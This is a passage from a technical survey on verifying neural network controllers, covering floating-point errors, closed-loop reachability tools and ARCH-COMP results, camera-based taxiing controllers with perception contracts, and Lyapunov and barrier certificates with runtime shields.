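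A more direct approach is to verify the program code itself. Software verifiers already model floating-point arithmetic, so Manino and colleagues tested eight of them on 912 problems about neural network code in C. With 15 minutes per problem, the tools gave the correct answer in 11% of cases on average and a wrong answer in 3%. The set includes 296 problems on small control networks for tasks such as balancing a pole and docking a spacecraft. CBMC solved 80 of these, and the other tools solved none. Across the whole set, about a quarter of CBMC's definite answers were wrong, and all of these wrong answers reported faults that don't exist. Verifying the deployed code is therefore possible in principle, but current software verifiers can't do it reliably for networks of useful size.

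Two projects try to make the model match the program more closely. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026) built *TorchLean*, which uses a single definition of a network, written in the proof assistant Lean, both to run the network and to prove properties of it. The definition covers exact and finite-precision arithmetic. Calculations on a graphics processor still take place outside Lean, and *TorchLean* clearly marks that boundary.

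*Lazy Arithmetic using Systolic Arrays for Closing the Verification Gap* (Kushner, McCleeary and Brain, 2026) proposes making the program behave like the real-number model. Its arithmetic computes the most significant part of each number first and the rest only as needed. A ReLU often needs very little, because the sign of the sum shows whether the neuron is on. In one example network, 92% of the comparisons needed only the first part. Max-pooling needed more, and comparing two exactly equal values could take more than 1,000 parts. The method is still slow in software, and the special hardware for it is unfinished.

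Kushner and colleagues also warn that radiation or a deliberate attack can flip bits in a chip's memory. A proof about the original weights does not cover the altered ones, even if the arithmetic is exact. They propose triplicating the most significant parts of the calculation to protect against this.

### Designs without rounding differences

Engineers can avoid most of these problems by using integers. Integer addition gives the same result in any order, provided no number grows too large for its storage. Kresse and Lampert's integer controllers have enough storage for every intermediate sum, and they use stored thresholds instead of floating-point rescaling between layers. The only floating-point operation left is converting the measurements to integers, and many real sensors already supply integers.

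The main advantage of an integer controller is that a proof about it applies to every device that runs the controller. Like other quantised networks, such a controller is not necessarily easier to verify.

Rounding only the inputs can help with both problems. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (Jia and Rinard, 2021) adds a layer that rounds each measurement to one of a limited number of values before it reaches the ACAS Xu networks. A verifier can then run the network on every combination of these values. If it does this on the deployed program, or an accurate simulation of it, floating-point errors can't invalidate the result, because the outputs already include them. This works only if the program always gives the same output for the same input, so engineers must also fix the order of its operations.

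Bak and Tran extended the idea to the closed loop. When a proof failed for the rounded system, they used finer rounding until they found a collision in the original system. They also showed that the rounded system is safe under stricter assumptions about the speed of the aircraft it controls. As with other finite partitions, the number of input combinations limits this approach to controllers with few inputs.

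The lookup-table controllers go one step further, because a verifier can analyse the same logic circuit that runs on the chip.

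## Coupling between the controller, its sensors and the system it steers

Even a proof about the exact circuit on a chip covers only the controller, which is one part of a closed loop. The coupling between the controller, its sensors and the system it steers can make the loop much harder to verify than the neural network alone.

### Why a proof about the network is not enough

Suppose the gap between two cars differs from the desired gap by x metres, where x lies between −1 and 1. At every step a network chooses a correction u, and the difference becomes x + u. If the network computes exactly u = −x/2, the difference halves at every step and is at most a millimetre after ten steps.

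A verifier that analyses only the network can prove that u always lies between −0.5 and 0.5. This range is exact, so a better verifier could not narrow it. But it allows a correction of +0.5 when x is 1, which the network would never output. Based on the two ranges alone, the next difference could be anything from −1.5 to 1.5. Each step multiplies the range by 1.5, so after ten steps the bound is 58 metres. The analysis therefore cannot rule out a loss of control, even though the controller works perfectly.

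The ranges leave out the link between state and action, just as interval bounds inside a network leave out that two neurons read the same input. The verifier needs only an approximate link. If it can prove that u is always within 0.05 of −x/2, then the next difference is within 0.05 of x/2. The bound shrinks from 1 metre to 0.55, then to 0.325, and converges to 0.1.

### One step of reachability analysis

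Most closed-loop verifiers repeat four steps:

1. Take a set of states, such as a box of positions and speeds.
2. Bound the network's action over that set.
3. Put the bounds into the plant's equations and compute a set that contains every possible next state.
4. Enclose the result in a shape that the tool can store, and start again from there.

If none of these sets contains an unsafe state, the loop is safe over the period the calculation covers. For a plant that changes in discrete time steps, Li and colleagues show how α,β-CROWN's bounding library can merge the second and third steps by treating the network and the plant's equations as one formula. This preserves the link between state and action within each time step.

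Most real plants keep moving between commands, so a tool must also enclose that motion. Many tools use Taylor models, which describe a quantity as a polynomial plus an interval that covers the error. *Parallel Differentiable Reachability for Learning and Planning* (Shen and Chou, 2026) explains how to construct them. The tool divides the time between two commands into short pieces. For each piece, it computes a polynomial that approximately solves the equations of motion and guesses an interval for the error. It then puts the polynomial and the guess into the equations and integrates. If the resulting error fits inside the guess, the guess is a valid bound and the tool can tighten it. Otherwise, the tool tries a larger interval.

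The fourth step adds its own error, called wrapping error, which matters for any vehicle that turns. Suppose the set of states is a square, and the plant rotates it by 45 degrees at every step without changing its size. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to draw a larger upright square around the tilted one, which makes the sides √2 times as long at each step. After ten steps the sides are 32 times too long.

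### Keeping the link over many steps

In *Closing the Loop*, Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026) distinguish two ways of running the calculation. Concrete analysis stores only a box after each step, so it loses the dependencies between variables. Symbolic analysis writes each later state as a function of the starting state, plus an error. In the car example, the difference after two steps is within 0.075 of x₀/4, where x₀ is the starting difference. Symbolic analysis gives tighter bounds but is slower, so they begin with boxes and use symbolic analysis only at the time steps where the boxes are too loose.

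The ARCH-COMP tools use several forms of symbolic analysis. CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach use Taylor models for the plant. CORA uses polynomial zonotopes, which extend ordinary zonotopes to also describe curved sets.

Such methods slow the growth of errors but do not stop it. Shen and Chou measured this for a neural controller on a simulated quadrotor, comparing the volume of the computed set with the volume that sampled trajectories covered. The computed set was typically 1.9 times as large at their standard horizon and 18.6 times as large at five times that horizon. The second figure understates the error because it excludes the 42% of runs in which the computed set became infinite. Splitting the starting set into eight pieces reduced the ratio to 6.2 and the share of infinite sets to 24%.

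Tools that propagate only intervals do worse. Shen and Chou compared their own tool, DiffReach, with an interval method from immrax on the quadrotor's equations of motion. The interval method was slightly faster, but up to 95% of its sets became infinite.

### Results from ARCH-COMP 2026

Four tools took part in the 2026 competition, which had 12 benchmarks. The table covers every benchmark except VerticalCAS, whose proofs depend on simplified assumptions about the pilot. A time in seconds means the tool proved the requirement, "violated" means it found a counterexample, and a dash means its team reports neither.

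| Task | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | immrax |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Cart with a rotating weight, ReLU network | 4 | 9.0 | 2.9 | 66 | – |
| Same cart, sigmoid network | 4 | 4.7 | 7.1 | 0.1 | 0.04 |
| Unicycle | 4 | 8.0 | 10.5 | 7.1 | – |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 | 0.6 | 4.1 | violated |
| Double pendulum, looser limits | 4 | unknown | 67 | 825 | – |
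| Double pendulum, stricter limits | 4 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Airplane | 12 | violated | violated | violated | – |
| Attitude of a rigid body | 6 | 5.2 | 3.2 | 7.2 | unclear |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 | 3,466 | unknown | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | unknown | – | unknown | – |
| Obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 412 | 135 | – | – |
| Obstacle, trained on sets | 4 | 2.3 | 22 | 7.6 | 33 |
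| Pole on a cart | 4 | 227 (smaller start) | unknown | – | – |

The immrax results are not directly comparable with the others, because immrax models the network as updating its command continuously. For the attitude benchmark, its results table lists a violation, but the accompanying text reports a proof.

Docking and the pole on a cart are the only benchmarks with no definite answer for the full set of starting states. CORA proved the pole controller correct after reducing every starting range to 40% of its width, which leaves less than 3% of the original volume. Sasaki and colleagues report essentially the same outcomes as in 2025, when the benchmarks were identical. The main change was in speed, with JuliaReach's time for the double pendulum falling from 40 minutes to 14.

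Controller size explains little of the variation in verification time. The unicycle's network has 500 neurons, and three tools needed 7 to 11 seconds each. The quadrotor's network has 192, but the two tools that succeeded took 33 seconds and almost an hour. The attitude controller also has 192 neurons, but its plant has half as many state variables as the quadrotor, and three tools verified it within 8 seconds.

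In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) tested size more directly. For three of the ARCH tasks, they trained controllers with half as many neurons as the originals, the same number and twice as many. The largest networks had four times as many neurons as the smallest, but an ordinary forward analysis took only 3% longer for attitude control, 65% longer for the cart and 125% longer for the unicycle. Their time limit on each calculation may have hidden some of the increase in running time. Even so, the results suggest that shrinking the network may speed up verification much less in a closed loop than it does for a network alone.

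The plant's equations have a larger effect. The same training method produced the controllers for the single and double pendulums, and each task requires 20 decisions. But the double pendulum has twice as many state variables and far more complicated equations, in which each arm's motion affects the other's. Proofs for the single pendulum took a few seconds. Proofs for the double pendulum with the looser limits took 1 to 14 minutes, and CORA failed.

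But a simple plant does not guarantee that verification will succeed. The docking spacecraft obeys linear equations, and its controller is fairly small. Sasaki and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the requirement, a speed limit that varies nonlinearly with position. There may be other causes, because CORA's team reports that the reachable set "explodes over time". Kresse and colleagues later proved that their own controllers satisfy the same kind of speed limit, so the choice of controller also matters.

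### Analysing the whole loop at once

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett apply branch and bound to the whole closed loop in a tool called CLIPPER. It joins copies of the network and the plant's equations, one pair for each time step, into a single formula. If the bounds are too loose, CLIPPER can split a neuron into cases, as a verifier for a single network does. It can also split the range of a state variable at any time step, including in the middle of the manoeuvre. With the number of pieces held at 96, allowing splits in the middle made the final set 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller than splitting only the starting states, and took 15 to 25% longer.

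They tested CLIPPER on versions of the ARCH benchmarks in which the plant jumps from one decision to the next:

next state = current state + rate of change × time step

CLIPPER computed usable reachable sets for 10 of 12 problems, compared with 8 for CORA. Eight of the 12 requirements actually hold, and CLIPPER proved six of them. Times in seconds for these eight were:

| Problem | CLIPPER | CORA |
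|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 0.5 | 60 |
| Cart, ReLU network | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Unicycle | 79 | 13 |
| Attitude | 3.5 | failed |
| Obstacle, ordinary training | 865 | 265 |
| Obstacle, trained on sets | 106 | 7.4 |
| Quadrotor | failed | failed |
| Docking | failed | failed |

CORA is faster on the unicycle and obstacle tasks. Akinwande and colleagues think this is because the vehicles turn, which rotates the reachable set, and CLIPPER stores its sets as upright boxes.

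The change from smooth motion to jumps also altered some verdicts. ARCH tools proved that the single pendulum and two of the cart controllers meet their requirements when the plant moves continuously between commands, but all three fail them in the version with jumps.

To check a safety property, the FaBRIC strategy computes forward from the starting states for most of the time steps. It then computes backward from the unsafe states to find all the states from which the loop could reach them in the remaining steps. The loop is safe if the forward sets contain no unsafe states and the last of them doesn't overlap the backward sets. The backward steps are harder because the tool has to work out which inputs could have produced a given action, so at least three quarters of the steps are forward.

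On the 50-step unicycle task, FaBRIC analyzed 47 steps forward and 3 backward. With the medium-sized controller, it took about 260 seconds to prove safety and another 261 to prove that the vehicle reaches its goal. Forward analysis alone took 1,158 seconds but proved both properties in a single run, so FaBRIC was about 2.2 times as fast overall, although comparing each property separately gives 4.4. On the cart task, which was already easy, FaBRIC was several times slower. On attitude control, it proved safety 1.7 times as fast as forward analysis but took longer to prove both properties.

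### Design choices that keep the sets small

A shorter sampling interval gives the verifier more steps to analyse and more opportunities to add errors. The pole controller acts every 0.02 seconds for 10 seconds, so it makes 500 decisions, while no other benchmark in the competition needs more than 50. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that most tools failed because of this high frequency. If each step made the computed set of reachable states 1% wider than it should be, and these errors compounded, the set would be 64% too wide after 50 steps and about 145 times its correct width after 500.

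A longer interval also has drawbacks. The plant moves further on each command, so the tool has to enclose a longer stretch of motion, and the controller reacts later. On Ivanov and colleagues' racetrack, such a delay greatly hindered the proofs. A sensible starting point is the longest interval at which the controller still performs well. None of these studies varied only the interval, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

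Designers can also choose how strongly the controller reacts to small changes in its inputs. Uncertainty about the state passes through the network at each step, and a network that reacts sharply enlarges it. On the obstacle task, CROWN-Reach had to split the starting set into 640 pieces to verify the controller with ordinary training, but only 25 to verify the one trained on sets. CLIPPER verified the set-trained controller eight times as fast as the other.

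A controller can behave smoothly without smooth activation functions. JuliaReach took 66 seconds to verify the cart's ReLU controller and had to split the starting states into 240 boxes. It verified the sigmoid controller in 0.1 seconds without splitting. But CROWN-Reach was faster on the ReLU controller, and the two problems also differ in training, sampling interval and length. The comparison does show that a sigmoid network can be easy to verify in a closed loop if the tool handles smooth functions well.

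Fewer state variables also help, especially when a proof requires splitting the starting set. The 1,024 pieces CROWN-Reach used for the quadrotor, for example, came from cutting three of the starting ranges into eight parts each and a fourth into two. A controller that reads only a few measurements simplifies the network's part of the calculation, but the verifier still has to track every variable that affects the plant's motion.

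How the variables interact can matter more than how many there are. Shen and Chou computed reachable sets for six simulated quadrotors connected by spring-like forces, with 72 state variables in total. Over 100 steps, the computed position ranges were on average 1.37 times as wide as those of the sampled motion, and the calculation took 0.2 seconds. A robot arm with ten joints has 40 state variables, but each joint affects everything beyond it. Its computed set was 1.75 times as wide as the sampled one in one direction and almost twice as wide in the other. Splitting the starting set into 512 pieces reduced both ratios to about 1.5.

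### Training on reachable sets

Designers can also make small reachable sets a goal of training. Shen and Chou add a penalty to the usual loss:

total loss = tracking error + λ log(1 + W)

W is the sum of the reachable set's widths over all variables and time steps, and λ sets the penalty's strength. DiffReach computes how W changes with each weight, so training can adjust the weights to shrink the sets. The logarithm keeps a few very large sets from dominating the loss. Early in training the sets can grow large enough to make learning unstable, so the program begins with a single time step and gradually extends the horizon.

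This works only if the verifier is fast, because training calls it repeatedly. On a randomly initialised network, DiffReach was about 100 times as fast as a CROWN analysis that carries bounds through all time steps together, and its reachable sets were only slightly larger.

Shen and Chou trained networks for a quadrotor and for a robot that pushes a T-shaped object, then tested them on 1,000 random starting sets. The penalty made the computed sets much smaller and reduced ordinary performance only slightly. Some of the networks were controllers, and others were learned models of how the object or quadrotor moves. A proof still has to allow for the errors in those models.

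The obstacle benchmark is independent evidence that such training helps, because all four tools verified the controller trained on sets and only two verified the other. As with training for stable neurons, the penalty may also discourage useful behaviour. The tracking error in the loss counteracts this only in the situations that training covers.

### Cameras

The controller discussed so far takes a few numbers as input, such as speed and distance. A camera instead supplies thousands of pixel values, far too many for a verifier to split the range of each.

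A more basic problem is stating the property. An engineer can write down a range of distances, but nobody can write down exactly which combinations of pixel values look like a runway. According to *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024), no established mathematical method describes the range of real images a controller may encounter. Allowing every combination of pixel values does not work either, because verifiers then always find counterexamples, but these are images without texture that no camera would produce, as Cheng, Huang and colleagues report in *Towards Safety Verification of Direct Perception Neural Networks* (2020).

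A proof can show that a network tolerates small changes to each pixel. That proof covers noise, but not larger changes, such as different lighting or skid marks on a runway.

### Steering an aircraft along a runway

The standard test case is TaxiNet, a network that helps a small aircraft taxi along a runway. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the system. A camera on the right wing of a Cessna 208B views the runway, and software reduces each picture to 8 by 16 grey pixels. From these 128 values the network estimates two numbers, the distance p from the centre line in metres and the heading error θ in degrees. A simple rule then sets the steering angle:

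φ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

The aircraft moves at 5 metres per second and its wheels are 5 metres apart from front to back, so its position and heading change as follows in each time step Δt:

p ← p + 5Δt sin θ

θ ← θ + Δt tan φ

The network passes only the two estimates to the controller, and everything after that is ordinary control with two state variables. An engineer can therefore calculate how perception errors affect the aircraft without looking at any pixels. If the network always reports a position 1 metre too far to the right, the aircraft settles 1 metre to the left of the centre line, because the rule gives a steering angle of zero there. A constant heading error of 5 degrees shifts the aircraft by 0.44 × 5 / 0.74, or about 3 metres.

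A perception contract turns this reasoning into a proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) defines it by two conditions. First, for every state and environment it covers, the contract allows every estimate the perception network may return. Second, the loop stays in a chosen set of safe states for any estimates the contract allows. For TaxiNet, a contract might state that p is within 1 metre of the truth and θ within 3 degrees. Verifying the second condition does not involve the camera, so a team could replace the perception network and keep that part of the proof, provided the new network also meets the contract.

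The error limits can depend on environmental conditions. *Refining Perception Contracts* (2023) introduces DaRePC, an algorithm that starts from the safety requirement and sampled images and refines the contract step by step. It identifies environmental conditions under which an automated landing system is safe, so an operator can restrict landings to those conditions.

### A learned stand-in for the camera

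Katz and colleagues trained a second network to imitate the camera. They collected 10,000 images from a flight simulator along a 200-metre stretch of one runway, with the aircraft up to 11 metres from the centre line and turned by up to 30 degrees. This network, called a generator, takes the aircraft's offset p, its angle θ and two extra numbers between −1 and 1, and produces an 8-by-16 image. The extra numbers represent variation that p and θ do not determine, such as which part of a centre-line dash is visible.

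They then connected the generator's output to TaxiNet's input. The combined network has four inputs instead of 128, and ordinary closed-loop methods apply to it. To make the generator suitable for verification, they first trained a more complex one that produced realistic images and then distilled it into a small ReLU network. Training the small network directly against a discriminator worked less well because the resulting images lacked variety.

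They verified the loop by bounding the steering angle in each cell of a grid and then following Julian and Kochenderfer's method for VerticalCAS. This proved that, for every image the generator can produce, the aircraft stays on the runway and moves close to the centre line within a few seconds.

In Freedman's terms, lighting and runway markings are hidden inputs to a camera-based controller, because they can change the steering command even when position and heading stay the same. His first repair is to turn hidden inputs into declared ones, and the generator's two extra numbers do this for part of the variation. His warning that the tested component may differ from the deployed one also applies.

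The method used by Katz and colleagues loses precision for the same reason as the car example. Cai, Fan and Bak (2024), in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, point out that it combines the highest heading in a cell with the highest steering angle anywhere in that cell. Under TaxiNet's steering rule, however, a larger heading error leads to a smaller steering angle. The method then replaces the result with all the grid cells it touches, which adds another error at each step.

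Cai and colleagues reduce the first error by adding the plant's equations to the network as a further layer, so that the verifier bounds the next heading directly. The heading equation contains a tangent, so if loose bounds allow a steering angle of 90 degrees, the bound on the next heading becomes infinite. For smaller ReLU networks, they therefore use a slower analysis that keeps the exact relation between state and steering. To reduce the second error, they connect several time steps into one larger network and return to the grid less often.

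The set of states in which the aircraft finally settles was 2.75 times as large with the earlier method as with the new one. The difference was greater for an emergency braking system whose generated images have about 3,000 values, 24 times as many as the aircraft's. Its networks also include convolutional and transformer layers. The earlier method could not prove any starting state safe, whereas the new one could verify some sets of states. Preserving the link between state and action can therefore determine whether safety can be proved at all.

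### The unproved assumption about perception

Each of these proofs assumes either that the generator can produce every image the real camera might, or that the real perception network keeps its contract, and nobody has proved either assumption. Cai and colleagues acknowledge that safety with generated images does not guarantee safety in the real world. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* states that researchers check the contract against data because the perception software and its dependence on the environment are too complex to analyse. TaxiNet's images all came from one simulator and 200 metres of one runway, so the proof may not cover rain or a repainted centre line.

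Katz and colleagues measure how well the generator covers the training images. For each one, a verifier searches for the closest image that the generator can produce for the same state. If the distances are small, the generator reproduces the training data well. This check can expose a poor generator, but it does not test conditions missing from the data. A small distance between two images also does not guarantee that the network gives similar estimates for both.

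Cheng and colleagues studied an Audi network that reads a camera image and suggests where the car should go next. They trained a small classifier to recognise, from values in one of the network's last layers, whether the road bends to the right. The verifier ignores the earlier layers and looks for values in that layer that the classifier labels as a right-hand bend but that make the network steer left. It assumes that the layer's values stay within the limits observed on the training images, and a monitor checks this while the car is driving and warns if they don't.

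They proved that the network never suggests steering far to the left on a right-hand bend. They could not prove that it never suggests going straight, and suspect that the cause is a flaw in the network itself. The limits on single neurons were often too loose, so they also recorded the differences between neighbouring neurons. The proof also doesn't cover bends that the classifier fails to recognise. For some properties, such as whether there is traffic in the next lane, the classifier did little better than chance, probably because the network's last layers had discarded that information.

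Another reply is that the remaining assumption is easier to test than the safety of the whole system, because a tester can check a perception contract one image at a time, without simulating the events that might follow. But if a team checks 10,000 independent images and finds no violation, it can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1 in 3,300 images violate the contract. At ten images a second, that could still mean a violation every five or six minutes. Many would be harmless, since a single bad estimate may hardly move the aircraft, but a proof that assumes the contract always holds does not cover any violation.

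A narrow interface between perception and control is still worth having. A verifier can verify the control part for every perception error within stated limits, and engineers can separately test whether the perception network stays within them. If the controller turns pixels directly into steering commands, there is no intermediate estimate to compare with the truth, and the proof has to rely on a model of the images.

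## Certificates and runtime checks built in with the controller

Following a closed loop step by step takes a lot of computation, and the proof usually covers only a limited period. Designers can avoid much of this work by building the controller together with something that makes it easier to check. Chip designers and programmers routinely build in such aids. Some chips contain extra logic that tests the rest of the circuit, and many programs contain assertions that stop the program when something has gone wrong.

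A neural controller can come with a certificate, a function of the system's state. If a verifier proves before deployment that this function meets certain conditions, the closed loop is stable or safe. A controller can also come with a runtime check, a small program that examines each command during operation and overrides dangerous ones.

### Lyapunov functions

Programmers often prove that a loop in a program will end by finding a quantity that shrinks on every pass and cannot fall below zero. A Lyapunov function does the same job for a closed loop. It resembles the energy of a pendulum with friction, which keeps falling until the pendulum hangs still. Write x for the state, x* for the target state and g(x) for the state one decision later. The conditions on a Lyapunov function V over a set S are:

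V(x*) = 0

V(x) > 0 for every other x in S

V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) for every x in S

Here κ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. As long as the state stays in S, V is at most (1 − κ)^k times its starting value after k decisions. With κ = 0.1, V falls to about 0.5% of that value or less after 50 decisions, and the state approaches the target.

The verifier checks the third condition for a single step, and the result covers any number of steps. It therefore does not have to compute a long chain of reachable sets, in which errors could build up from one step to the next. However, the condition has to hold everywhere in S, including states that the loop would rarely visit.

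The loop must also stay in S once it starts there. Li and colleagues explain how to ensure this with a verifier that accepts only boxes. The user picks a box B and a threshold ρ, and S consists of the states in B where V(x) < ρ. For every x in B, the verifier checks that either V(x) ≥ ρ, or the next state is in B and V has fallen as required. If the check succeeds, every state in S leads to another state in S, and S is proved to be part of the region of attraction, the set of starting states from which the system settles at the target.

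For a plant in continuous time, the condition is about the rate at which V changes:

∇V(x) · f(x) ≤ −κV(x)

where f(x) is the rate of change of the state under the controller, and ∇V is the gradient of V.

The method can also allow for disturbances. If a disturbance can add at most ν to V at each step, V eventually settles at or below ν/κ. In the earlier two-car example, x was the difference from the desired gap, and the network's correction was always within 0.05 of −x/2. With V = |x|, κ is 1/2 and ν is 0.05, so the difference ends up no larger than 0.1 metres, the same limit that the step-by-step calculation gave.

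The choice V = |x| works there because the state is a single number. A car at exactly the right gap but closing at 5 metres per second will first move away from that gap, so V must also depend on speed. For most neural controllers, a suitable formula is difficult to find by hand, so researchers train a second network, or a simpler function with adjustable coefficients, to serve as V.

### Barrier functions

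A barrier function h proves safety without requiring the system to settle anywhere. It is zero or positive on a set of safe states and negative outside. In continuous time, the condition on every state in the set is

∇h(x) · f(x) ≥ −αh(x)

for some α > 0. The value of h may fall while it is positive, but at the edge of the set, where h = 0, it cannot fall any further.

The gap between two cars is not a suitable barrier function by itself, because a collision can become unavoidable while the gap is still large. Suppose that the lead car holds a constant speed, the gap is d, the closing speed is v and the strongest possible braking is b. A better choice is

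h = d − v²/(2b)

which subtracts the distance needed to stop closing. With b = 5 metres per second squared and a closing speed of 20 metres per second, this distance is 40 metres. At a gap of 30 metres, h is −10 and no command can prevent a crash.

If the car brakes at rate a, h changes at the rate v(a/b − 1), which is zero under full braking. So every safe state has at least one command that keeps the car safe, which makes h a control barrier function. Li and colleagues point out that if the command enters the plant's equations linearly, the verifier only has to test the most extreme commands.

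VNN-COMP's benchmark of learned safety certificates covers nine control tasks. According to Ladner and colleagues, the verifier must prove that every state the certificate marks as safe obeys the safety limits and that the control loop cannot leave this set. These proofs have to cover the whole state space, whereas most of the competition's other benchmarks cover only small regions around particular inputs.

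### Training the controller and certificate together

Ledesma Martin and Pauli (2026), in *Learning and Verifying Stabilizing Controllers with Structured Neural Control Lyapunov Functions*, train a controller and its Lyapunov function as follows:

1. Train the controller to imitate a simple linear controller, which standard methods can compute from the plant's equations near the target.
2. Train V to meet the Lyapunov conditions for this controller.
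3. Train both together. At regular intervals, a gradient search looks for states where V does not fall, and the program adds them to the training data.
4. Give the pair to a verifier. If the proof fails, add the verifier's counterexamples to the data and return to step 3.

In step 4, the verifier divides the states into boxes and computes an upper bound on V(g(x)) − V(x) in each. If every bound is negative, the proof succeeds. The verifier skips a small area around the target, where V is already so close to zero that it can hardly fall. The proof therefore shows that the system gets close to the target, but not that it converges to it.

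The first two steps matter because joint training from random weights often fails. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of training a controller to balance a pole on a cart. Searching for counterexamples from the start never produced a provably stable controller. The paper's first stage alone, which trains on states from both inside and outside the estimated region of attraction, produced controllers that worked in simulation but that the verifier could not prove stable. Running the first stage and then the counterexample search produced a provably stable controller every time.

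A controller can still be hard to verify after training removes counterexamples one by one, because the Lyapunov function V may fall at every tested state while the verifier's bounds remain loose. Shi, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound for Lyapunov-stable Neural Control*, therefore train on boxes of states as well as single points. The loss includes the verifier's bound on the worst violation in each box, and the program splits any box where that bound is too loose. For a drone moving in a vertical plane, the number of boxes grew from about 46,000 to 29 million. α,β-CROWN can then start its proof from these boxes.

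The table compares this approach with an earlier counterexample method by Yang and colleagues. The percentages give the size of the proved region relative to the box of states that Shi and colleagues considered, and the times are for verification only.

| System | State variables | Counterexamples | Training on boxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 2 | 42%, 33 s | 88%, 1.8 s |
| Path tracking | 2 | 51%, 39 s | 58%, 3.0 s |
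| Pendulum, angle sensor only | 4 | 27%, 94 s | 52%, 5.3 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | – | 8%, 2.7 s |
| Vertical take-off aircraft | 6 | – | 0.9%, 16 s |
| Planar drone | 6 | 0.06%, 1.1 h | 1.0%, 49 s |
| Planar drone, distance sensors only | 8 | 0.0007%, 8.9 h | 0.1%, 0.8 h |

The small percentages in the lower rows are not as bad as they look, because a ball that touches every face of an eight-dimensional cube fills only 1.6% of it.

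Four of the last system's eight variables are physical, and the other four are the errors in the controller's estimates of them. The controller reads distance sensors, so a second network has to estimate the state. The certificate therefore also covers the memory that this estimate requires.

Shi and colleagues compared training times on five systems. Training on boxes was faster than the counterexample method for two of them and slower for the other three, where the extra training time can cancel out the time saved in verification. Training and verification together took 1.5 hours for the six-variable drone, compared with 1.2 hours for the counterexample method, and 2.8 hours for the eight-variable system, compared with 9. The controllers are very small, with eight neurons in each hidden layer.

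Those results are for plants that move in discrete steps. The continuous-time condition is harder to verify because it multiplies the gradient of V by the plant's equations, and linear bounds on products are often loose. In the two-stage study, α,β-CROWN verified systems with two variables in about 4 seconds, while dReal, an older general-purpose solver, took between 2 minutes and 11 hours. α,β-CROWN took 21 hours for the pole on a cart, although the proved region was several hundred times as large as those from earlier methods. For the planar drone, α,β-CROWN took 58 hours and proved only that the drone's state cannot leave a certain set.

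α,β-CROWN does well when the plant is easier to bound. VNN-COMP 2026 had a stability benchmark in which a small ReLU network replaces the drone's equations of motion. The tool settled all 80 problems, with 68 proofs and 12 counterexamples.

### Choosing the form of the certificate

A designer can choose a formula for V that meets some of the conditions whatever the weights are. One option is

V(x) = |φ(x) − φ(x*)| + ε‖x − x*‖₁

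where φ is any network, ε is a small positive number and ‖·‖₁ is the sum of absolute values. This V is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, so the verifier only has to prove that it falls.

Ledesma Martin and Pauli compared six forms of V, with five training runs for each. After the first proof, they enlarged the verified box ring by ring without retraining. For each system, the table gives the average area of the proved region before and after this enlargement for four of the six forms.

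| Form of V | Pendulum, before and after enlarging | Path tracking, before and after enlarging |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 40, 194 | 9.8, 16 |
| Ordinary network, positive by construction | 25, 112 | 7.4, 8.6 |
| Network between two quadratic limits | 132, 821 | 13.6, 24 |
| Quadratic function | 60, 324 | 12.1, 56 |

Making an ordinary network positive by construction left one fewer condition to prove, but this had no apparent advantage in itself. The proved regions were smaller on average, and training needed more rounds with the verifier (9.4 instead of 5.4 on the pendulum). Results varied widely between runs, so these differences may be due to chance.

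The shape of V mattered more. In the third row, the network's structure keeps V between ‖x‖²/8 and 2‖x‖², where ‖x‖ is the distance from the target. This prevents the sets where V is below a threshold from being very long and thin. The proved region must be one of these sets and fit inside the verified box. A circle that touches all four sides of a square covers 79% of it, while an ellipse of the same length but a tenth of the width covers only 8%. Bringing the two limits on V closer together increased the pendulum's proved region from 232 to 1,511, though with only one run per setting.

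The quadratic function did surprisingly well on path tracking, where it gave the largest region after enlarging and took less than half as long as the network with two limits. Shi and colleagues also used quadratic functions for the cart and the flying vehicles. A neural controller does not need a neural certificate, and a quadratic one is a sensible first choice.

### Runtime checks

A runtime check can make a system safe even if nobody has proved anything about the network. Lui Sha described one such design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. It combines a complex controller, a simpler and more trustworthy fallback, and a switch that gives control to the fallback before the system reaches a state the fallback could not handle. Sha's example was the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

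A shield is similar but works on individual commands, replacing an unsafe command with a safe one and leaving the network in control at the next step. Alshiekh and colleagues applied shields to reinforcement learning in 2018. Their shields can also give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from.

A shield can be built directly from the barrier function for the two cars. In a state where d ≥ v²/(2b), the shield calculates where the network's command would put the cars 0.1 seconds later. If the inequality would still hold, the shield accepts the command. Otherwise it brakes fully.

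Suppose the gap is 45 metres, the closing speed is 20 metres per second, b is 5, and the network keeps outputting an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. The first command would leave a gap of 43.0 metres, and the car would need 40.8 to stop closing, so the shield accepts it. The second command would leave 41.0 metres, but the car would need 41.6, so the shield brakes instead.

The shield accepts a command only after checking that the inequality will hold, and if it brakes instead, h stays constant. The inequality therefore holds at every step while the cars are closing, whatever the network does. This proof does not use the network's weights, so it remains valid when engineers retrain the network.

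A shield could test each command as it arrives and so enforce the rules that Teuber and colleagues used for their cruise controller. The rule that blocks a second reversal in VerticalCAS is also a runtime check.

A certificate can also help determine when to switch to a fallback. If the fallback has a Lyapunov function V with a proved region V(x) < ρ, the switch can hand control to it before V reaches ρ.

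### What engineers still have to prove

The check has to be correct and finish on time at every step. It is usually a short program without a neural network, so ordinary software verification is realistic. But it also depends on accurate measurements. If a sensor reports a gap of 60 metres when it is actually 40, the shield will accept dangerous commands. A controller that relies on a camera may therefore need a separate sensor, such as radar, for its check.

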